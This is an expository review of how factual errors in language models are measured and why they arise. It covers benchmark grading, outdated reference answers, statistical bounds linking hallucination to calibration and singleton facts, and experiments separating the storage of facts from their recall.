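Newer models still fail to challenge many false assumptions in questions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote questions about health, science and general knowledge that expressed an assumption with varying strength. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were 2–11% more accurate than other models but failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions. The reasoning models' results also depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption.

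Telling someone that a sound question rests on a mistake is a factual error, so correcting users more often is not always an improvement. A common method has a language model list the assumptions in a question and then check each one. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that did better on questions with false assumptions tended to do worse on ordinary ones, because weak fact-checking also rejected true assumptions. Many test sets hide this problem because they contain a larger share of false assumptions than ordinary use does.

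### Answers at different levels of detail

Barack Obama was born on 4 August 1961, and "1961" is also a correct answer to the question of when he was born. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a test called GRANOLA-EQ around this point. They gave each of 12,452 questions an ordered set of answers, from the most specific to the least, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the set could be the Barbican Centre, London and the UK. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness is

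exp(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the position of the matching level and λ controls how fast the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, the Barbican Centre would score 1, London 0.61 and the UK 0.37. An answer that matches no level scores 0.

When Google's PaLM 2-L answered in the usual way, 49.5% of its answers matched the original reference, 5.6% matched only a less specific one, and 44.9% matched neither. Differences in detail therefore explained only about one in nine of the answers that didn't match the original reference.

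A more common problem was that models gave more detail than they could support. Asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are false, though the year is right each time. Yona and colleagues then had a model generate several answers and report only what they had in common, which here would be "1958". With this method, the gap between the two ways of scoring grew to nearly 20 percentage points.

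Coarse answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. A correct guess is still true, but it is weak evidence of parametric knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) avoid deciding how much credit such answers deserve by leaving them out of the score. Their grader labels an answer "incorrect" only if it contradicts the facts, and it has a separate label for answers at another level of detail. They also exclude answers the grader could not verify and questions the model did not attempt. Together, these exclusions made up less than 5% of responses.

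### False items and missing items

A model can get a list wrong by including a false item or leaving out a true one. El Hamdani and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which teams Lionel Messi has played for. The reference answer is the Argentina national team, Inter Miami, FC Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain. In their example, the model names the same three clubs but gives the Spain national team instead of Argentina's, so precision and recall are both 3/4. If the model had named only the three clubs, its answer would have contained nothing false and precision would have been 1, but recall would still have been 3/4.

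An omission is a factual error when the answer is explicitly presented as complete. "Messi has played for only three teams" is false, even if the answer then names three teams he did play for. A bare list is harder to judge. Someone who asks which countries border Luxembourg will probably take "Belgium and France" as the full answer and so form a false belief. When counting errors, it is cleaner to record omissions separately and to call them factual errors only if the wording explicitly presents the answer as complete.

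Graders often give false answers, incomplete answers and refusals the same mark, so a reader who sees only that mark can't tell which one the model gave. Feng and colleagues told their annotators to label an answer incorrect if it contained a material factual error or lacked a required part. Their yes-or-no grading prompt also gave no credit to refusals or partly correct answers.

An item that isn't in the reference may also be true. The Natural Questions reference answer for strict nature reserves in the Philippines lists six places, and Kamalloo and colleagues describe it as far from comprehensive. A model that named a seventh real reserve would lose precision without making a factual error. References may also miss items in ListQA, where Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked each answer's completeness against a single Wikipedia table, and in MultiSpanQA, where each reference comes from one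 passage.

### How often the reference answer is at fault

In *When Benchmarks Age*, cited by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular datasets and found that 24–64% of time-sensitive items had outdated answers. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. In SelfAware, released in 2023, the reference answer for the world's most populous country was still China, although India has overtaken it.

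The 24–64% range covers only the time-sensitive questions, which are a minority in every dataset. Multiplying the first two columns of the table gives the share of all questions with outdated answers.

| Dataset | Time-sensitive questions (% of all) | Outdated answers (% of time-sensitive) | Outdated answers (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2 | 37.1 | 0.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 13.8 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
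| Natural Questions | 10.2 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6 | 36.9 | 7.2 |
| SelfAware | 11.2 | 28.3 | 3.2 |

Ageing alone therefore can't have changed overall scores on TriviaQA or Natural Questions much. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors too, since people who checked 105 of the retrieved answers judged 89.5% accurate.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say that outdated reference answers inflate models' scores. But in 70% of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, outdated references lowered the model's score, because its answers agreed with current facts more often than with the references.

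They also report how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer, but these rates are doubtful. On Natural Questions, 24.2% of time-sensitive questions had outdated references, and GPT-4o-mini was reportedly marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24.1%. It gave the current answer to only 37.0% of all time-sensitive questions, so these figures would mean it was right on nearly every question whose answer had changed but only about one in six of the rest. It is more likely that the language model that compared the answers gave inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also extracted some of the "current" answers from the search results, which may have favoured its own replies.

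Reference answers can be wrong from the start. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 ListQA questions against their source tables and found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. Checking against the tables cannot reveal mistakes in the tables themselves. Feng and colleagues reviewed the reference answers to 52 questions from older datasets and judged 38 acceptable, 11 partly wrong and 3 unresolved. El Hamdani and colleagues found errors in Wikidata, the database behind many question sets. For example, it listed "Fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences", a fellowship, as an award. Errors like this can cause correct answers to be penalised.

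### From string matching to LLM judges

Even with a perfect reference, a scoring program has to recognise correct answers that are worded differently. Exact match allows for little more than differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. Containment is looser and checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer. Both depend on word order. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a program that failed to match the reference "8 September 2010" to a sentence containing "September 8, 2010".

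The word-level F1 used for SQuAD measures token overlap regardless of word order, but it can score a false answer higher than a true one. If the reference for Bils's birthday is "December 1, 1958", the false answer "December 2, 1958" matches two of the three tokens and gets an F1 of 0.67, while the true answer "1958" gets 0.50.

Equivalence models are trained on people's judgements about whether two answers mean the same thing. One of them, BEM, is based on BERT. It takes the question, the reference answer and the language model's answer, and predicts whether the two answers are equivalent. Its training pairs were derived from SQuAD, where a passage limits the possible answers.

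An LLM judge is a language model that receives the same three texts in a prompt and labels the answer as correct or incorrect. It can also use its parametric knowledge, which may include, for example, the fact that Jicheng is an old name for Beijing, even if the reference gives only "Peking".

A model's score can depend heavily on the rule used to mark its answers. El Hamdani and colleagues cite a 2024 study of legal questions in which the small model Mistral-7B had an F1 of 7.8% under exact match and 60.1% under hand-written rules that allowed for valid variations.

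### How the rules compare with human judgement

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those.

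InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgement. With 64 example questions and answers in its prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%, which ranked it 11th of the 12 systems under exact match and first under human judgement. The best system under exact match, which searched Wikipedia, rose only from 53.2% to 73.1%. Exact match therefore penalised a closed-book model much more than a system trained to give answers in the dataset's style.

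Kamalloo and colleagues examined 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. About half had the same meaning as the reference answer, 20.6% were responses to list-style questions, and 15.0% differed from the reference in their level of detail. Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers accounted for another 14%. An InstructGPT judge rejected 149 of the 493 answers, and BEM rejected 217.

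The automatic graders also accepted false answers. When given no examples, InstructGPT tended to write long answers, and people rejected 86 of them. Of those 86, the InstructGPT judge accepted 30, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a newer judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They drew 998 answers from the collection built for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, in which five systems, including GPT-4, had answered questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two annotators labelled 400 of the answers after looking up the facts, without seeing the reference answers. The results below cover the 384 answers that ended up labelled correct or incorrect, weighted to represent the whole sample.

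| Scoring rule | Average credit given to incorrect answers (%) | Average credit withheld from correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| Token overlap | 6.9 | 66.6 |
| Containment | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| BEM | 39.5 | 15.3 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 2.7 | 19.8 |

Exact match did so badly partly because many of the answers were full sentences. In a pilot where Feng and colleagues asked models for concise answers only, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. The LLM judge was much better than string matching, but correct answers still received only about four-fifths of the credit they were due.

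Better matching can't remove all of these errors, because some come from the references. The collection already had labels that recorded whether each answer agreed with its references. Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were in fact correct, so counting every such answer as a hallucination would include many correct ones. Only about 4% of the answers labelled correct were wrong. These proportions will vary between tests, and this sample was chosen so that about half of its answers were labelled incorrect.

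Other recent studies report closer agreement between LLM judges and people, but they test something easier. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98.0% of answers to single-answer questions, 99.3% for questions with several answers and 100% for ambiguous ones. The annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, so these figures show that the judge applied the guidelines consistently, but not whether the reference answers were true.

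In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people used the official answers and the relevant laws to check a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed with the judge on 88.3% of the answers. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the judge rejected and people accepted, which made up 10.8% of all answers and 28% of the judge's rejections. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

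Most grading mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, so a tester who wants to count factual errors should start by rechecking the rejected answers. Feng and colleagues automated this with a grader called FactForm. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a material error. Otherwise it checks a short note that a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages it found by searching with only the question. FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit due to correct answers and gave 7.3% to incorrect ones. Its advantage came from answers that disagreed with the references, while the yes-or-no judge was more accurate on answers that agreed with them. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge model, FactForm had no clear advantage in average error over judges that saw only the references.

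The notes can also mislead. FactForm accepted "9" as the Beaufort number for a gale because its note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9.

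## Why pretraining produces plausible falsehoods: the statistical argument

Graders mark some true answers wrong, but language models also state many falsehoods. Repeating myths from the training data is only one cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training data were true. They link giving answers to the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, then show that even this task is impossible for some facts.

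### Judging answers and giving them

The "is it valid?" task is to label each response as valid or as an error. Half of the responses come from the pretraining text, which the argument assumes is free of errors, and the other half are chosen uniformly at random from E, the set of plausible errors. If p is the distribution of the pretraining text and |E| is the number of errors, a valid response x appears with probability p(x)/2 and each error with probability 1/(2|E|).

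A language model can sit this exam without further training, because it already gives every response a probability p̂(x). Kalai and colleagues label a response valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Leaving aside 29 February, a birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of exam responses that this rule labels wrongly. The model's error rate when it produces answers itself, err, then satisfies

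err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ measures how well calibrated the model is at the threshold.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold counts as a mistake on the exam, where it appears with probability 1/(2|E|). The model produces that same error with probability greater than 1/|E|, so the error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

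A valid response below the threshold is also a mistake on the exam. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. These mistakes then make up 15% of the exam. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output falls there too. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid responses and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false, so err again comes to about twice err_iiv. The term |V|/|E| allows for the valid part, and δ allows for any difference between the model's output and real text:

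δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

where T is the set of responses above the threshold.

The table applies the bound to three imaginary models asked for one person's birthday. We assume real text always gives the date. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V| is 2.

| How the model answers | Actual error rate | δ | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date with equal probability | 99.7% | 0 | 99.5% |
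| Always gives the same wrong date | 100% | 1 | None |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | None |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly. The other two models are as badly calibrated as possible, since real text never contains their answers to this question. One of them is always wrong and the other never is, so poor calibration doesn't by itself make a model truthful. The bound implies that a model can avoid errors on such questions only if it is poorly calibrated.

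### Why base models are calibrated

Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. Kalai and colleagues ask what would happen if someone multiplied the probability of every response in T by a factor s and rescaled the total to 1. The loss would change by

log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T)) − p(T) × log s

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), which equals δ up to sign. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training finds it.

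Measurements mostly support the premise. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this to open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and had another model group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Models trained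 to follow instructions were often overconfident, and writing out intermediate steps worsened calibration on mathematics. These experiments don't measure δ itself, so they support the premise only indirectly.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters only where err_iiv is large. A model can learn to recognise bad spelling because spelling follows patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern that it could learn. To model such "arbitrary facts", Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates. The training data may also contain examples in which the response is "I don't know".

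A model can memorise the birthdays it has seen, so its error rate depends on how often it is asked about someone whose birthday is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper about the frequencies of species. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 200/1,000, or 20%. This is because any of the 1,000 could equally well have been caught last, and each of those 200 would then have been the first of its species.

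Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to questions. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. They prove that, whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c and the minimum runs over all questions.

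Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. Its main step uses the fact that training can't depend on answers missing from the data, so one can treat the correct answers to those questions as if they were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the model labels valid, its expected misclassification rate on such a question is then one half. The earlier bound doubles the misclassification rate, so unseen questions contribute their full probability to it, and the singleton rate estimates that probability. The 2 in the second term comes from the two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for the risk of an unrepresentative sample, and its 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty.

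### The birthday example in numbers

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated. Having 364 wrong dates costs the guarantee 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The rest depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Deduction for sampling (percentage points) | Guaranteed error rate | Error rate achievable with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
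| 1 million | 11.8 | at least 7.7% | at most 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | at least 18.0% | at most 20.1% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing at this singleton rate. The constants are the same in the 2025 version of the paper and the 2026 *Nature* version. The last column comes from a companion result about a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, abstaining at the same rate as in real text. With enough data, the lower and upper limits both approach the singleton rate.

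Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of birthday facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Their description of this case, that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, could be misread as 20% of the people, and the difference can be large. If 1,000 examples mention 200 people once each and 10 celebrities 80 times each, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 95% of the people are singletons. If the data instead mentions 20 people once each and 80 people ten times each, 20% of the people are singletons but the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4%.

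The error rate in the theorem is also an average over questions in which people come up as often as they do in the training data. In the example with 10 celebrities, most questions would be about them, and the model would get those right. On a closed-book test with questions only about people missing from the data, a model that guesses evenly would have an error rate close to 100%.

### The earlier version

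Kalai and Vempala's paper, which first circulated in 2023, contains a simpler form of the theorem, without questions or abstentions. The model just produces statements. They call a fact that appears once in the training data a "monofact", and with n training documents and 99% certainty their bound is roughly

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

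For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, which lowers the bound by about 82 percentage points. At a monofact rate of 20%, the bound is therefore below zero and guarantees nothing. It is more useful for facts with vastly more false alternatives. Kalai and Vempala's example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. They suppose that half of such posts appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it described. The newer theorem requires far fewer false alternatives, so it can give a useful bound for birthdays.

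### How realistic the other assumptions are

The theorem's assumption of error-free training data favours the model. Real training data contains myths, such as Edison inventing the light bulb, and a model that repeats them makes errors beyond those the theorem accounts for. Removing every false statement would help, but it wouldn't supply the birthdays missing from the data. Adding examples of "I don't know" wouldn't be enough either, since the theorem already allows for them.

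The assumption that facts follow no pattern is more doubtful, because many facts that a model has never seen are partly predictable. For example, the composer Conti's Italian name narrows the birthplace to a few likely cities. If five cities were equally likely, a model that guessed would be wrong four times out of five on unseen composers. But the theorem would subtract 2/4, or 50 percentage points, from the singleton rate, so it would guarantee nothing at a rate of 20%. The theorem does not cover facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong.

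Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption. They suppose that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible but not certain, each with a probability between α and β of being true. When a model produces such statements, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each statement has a 50% chance of being true, the expected ratio is one true statement for each false one. With five equally likely birthplaces, it is one correct guess for every four wrong ones. Patterns in the training data therefore reduce the error rate on unseen facts, but a model that keeps guessing still makes errors unless the patterns determine the answer.

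The newer theorem also assumes that each fact has only one wording, as when a question fixes the format of a date. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can take several forms. Kalai and Vempala didn't need this assumption, because they defined calibration over pieces of information rather than strings of words. The assumption seems the least worrying of the theorem's premises, because Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated over meanings whether they answered in a word or a sentence.

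The singleton theorem doesn't explain every invented fact. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, these errors come from how the model stores or recalls facts. The theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate and doesn't cover them.

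### Experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, and the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A 50% hallucination rate when every fact is a monofact doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration also rose. They tested the direction of the relationship, not the exact inequality.

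They then fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained on data with fewer monofacts hallucinated less. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but weaker evidence about single mentions in particular, because their method also changed how often all the other facts appeared. None of the experiments involved pretraining a large model from scratch.

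Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the examples ten times each in the last part of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts held steady, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. But the same treatment made GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Their hallucination rate fell only when the repetition came at the start of training, by 8–10%. Today's chatbots resemble GPT-2 more than T5 because they predict text forwards, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on them. Miao and Kearns think the method makes a model favour facts it has seen repeatedly, and they warn that the model may bring up those facts too often.

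Uzunoglu and colleagues ran newer experiments on two families of open-weight models. They trained the models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and controlled the monofact rate of the training sets. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained with more monofacts found more of these answers, and the relationship weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. Because the researchers counted correct new statements rather than false ones, the experiments don't test the hallucination bound directly, but they support the underlying idea that training on many one-off facts leads a model to produce statements it has never seen.

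### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a stronger conclusion with a proof that borrows Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They use the definition described earlier, which counts any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination. They list all the models, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each input sᵢ is defined to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ through hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

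The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers as whatever the models didn't output, so we can learn little from it about how often a model will be wrong in the actual world. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make errors in practice, if people hardly ever type those inputs. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) summarizes this middle position.

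Kalai and colleagues replied in 2025 that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, as their bound requires. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their theorem does not prove hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while worsening calibration.

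Xu and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources. They still claim that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in "some formal world". But that world could differ from the real one. For example, the answer "Florence" would count as a hallucination in a formal world where Conti was born in Vienna, even though it is correct in the real world.

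Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the argument that hallucination is inevitable and add one based on the halting problem. No computer program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They prove that any model attempting this is wrong infinitely often, but the model in the proof may answer only yes or no. They write that refusal "reveals incompleteness", which is true, but an incomplete model need not have said anything false. Their proof that every model fails on infinitely many ordinary inputs also contains a mistake. They choose the model to contradict by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the construction contradicts each model only once. The version by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this problem.

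If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, then the reply from Kalai and colleagues succeeds, because abstaining is always possible. Their own mathematics shows how much depends on that option. When a model has to pick one of C answers, exactly one of them correct, and can't abstain, they prove a bound with no calibration term:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here, opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. In that situation, a model cannot avoid errors by being poorly calibrated.

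Giving up calibration isn't a general solution when abstention is allowed either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data. Under the 2023 assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen facts from falsehoods, they prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that more training data alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. To avoid hallucinating about arbitrary facts, then, a model has to stop making claims it hasn't seen in training. Developers can train models to abstain in such cases, but tests that give no credit for "I don't know" discourage them from doing so.

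### The price in breadth

A model that repeats only its training data avoids these errors but can produce far fewer statements. Das and Srivastava summarise Kleinberg and Mullainathan's 2024 study of this problem in an abstract setting. An algorithm receives examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings, and has to produce new strings from the same set without being told when it makes a mistake. A classical result from 1967 shows that such an algorithm can't in general identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid.

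However, its output may cover only part of the language. According to Kalai and colleagues, that work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and others show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid output. The repeated biographies in Miao and Kearns's experiments may be a small practical example of this, if the models made fewer false statements by repeating the same facts.

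An algorithm can't always hallucinate less by producing less of a language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth as the fraction of the language that an algorithm eventually produces. For any hallucination rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, the paper describes a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve both. No algorithm can achieve greater breadth for that collection, even by hallucinating more, or a lower hallucination rate, even by producing less of the language.

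## Facts not stored, facts not recalled, and the failure to abstain

The singleton theorem concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, but models also give false answers about facts that appear many times. Suppose a model says Conti was born in Rome when the right answer is Florence. Its weights may not contain the right answer, perhaps because few training texts mention it, or they may contain it but the question doesn't elicit it. Either way, the model also failed to abstain, since it could have answered "I don't know". A larger model or more training data can supply a missing fact, while a change in post-training or prompting may be enough to bring out a stored one.

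### Rare facts

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most knowledge in web-scale training text appears infrequently. Two studies from 2023 linked this to errors. According to *RPDR* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found that even large models struggled to memorise facts that rarely appear in pretraining data. Mallen and colleagues studied the same problem with PopQA. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes how researchers build such a test. They sample facts from Wikidata, turn them into questions and calculate how popular each subject is. They can then compare accuracy on famous and obscure subjects.

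Newer results are less uniform. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision and recall for 600 subjects in three popularity groups, estimating each subject's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it.

| Model | Precision: low, middle, high popularity | Recall: low, middle, high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.47 |
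| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 covered more of the reference facts for popular subjects than for obscure ones. But a larger share of GPT-5.4's items were also wrong for popular subjects (38%) than for obscure ones (31%). This may be because it makes fewer doubtful claims about subjects it has little information on. Rarity therefore predicts what a model will omit better than it predicts how much of its output will be false.

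Benchmark designers still use rare facts to make questions hard. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) draws its 1,094 closed-book questions from little-seen web text because leading models increasingly agree on the answers to common questions. It also tests whether a model can give several verified accounts of the same fact.

A model may have low accuracy on rare facts because it didn't store them in its weights, or because it stored them but has trouble producing them. Researchers usually read the 2023 results as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store everything, but the results are consistent with either explanation.

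### Telling storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to separate these explanations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and had it finish the sentence. A second version replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. Unlike the full source page, the preceding text doesn't reveal the answer, but it recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining.

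Recall is tested by four ordinary questions without the passage. Two are direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two are reversed ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"), with a different wording for each. The model answers every question eight times, and the grade for question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A model has *encoded* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions.

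Calderon and colleagues test recall with and without "thinking", meaning intermediate steps before the answer. They test storage only without it, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it had never stored. The combinations give five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
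| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The 13 models were the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, five GPT models from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.2, and four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion. Recall failures did not fall in the same way, and they made up a larger share of errors as models grew. They peaked at 33% of facts with thinking and 40% without.

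The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were recall failures, and the share was larger in stronger models.

Most failures on rare facts were also failures of recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. It therefore directly recalled about 60% of all rare facts and 84% of all popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, with the same recall rate, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

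GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its encoded facts when the question was reversed (74%) than when it was direct (82.9%). This gap is known as the "reversal curse". But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, so the models could pick out answers that they couldn't produce. This counts against earlier work, which often concluded that a model trained on "A is B" hadn't learned the link from B to A.

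Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Models built to think recovered 40–65% of facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking also made the answers to each question more consistently correct, which suggests that it didn't help merely by producing more varied answers, one of which would be right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models reach stored facts, since these questions need no chain of reasoning.

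The definitions make storage easier to show than recall, because storage requires only one success out of two, while recall requires four out of four. A model that answers both direct questions and one reversed question correctly still counts as failing to recall the fact, so the 26–34% is not the rate at which these models would answer an ordinary question wrongly. The passage may also make some answers guessable, although the builders tried to exclude such cases. Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, so the results may not extend to facts such as the birthday of someone with no Wikipedia page.

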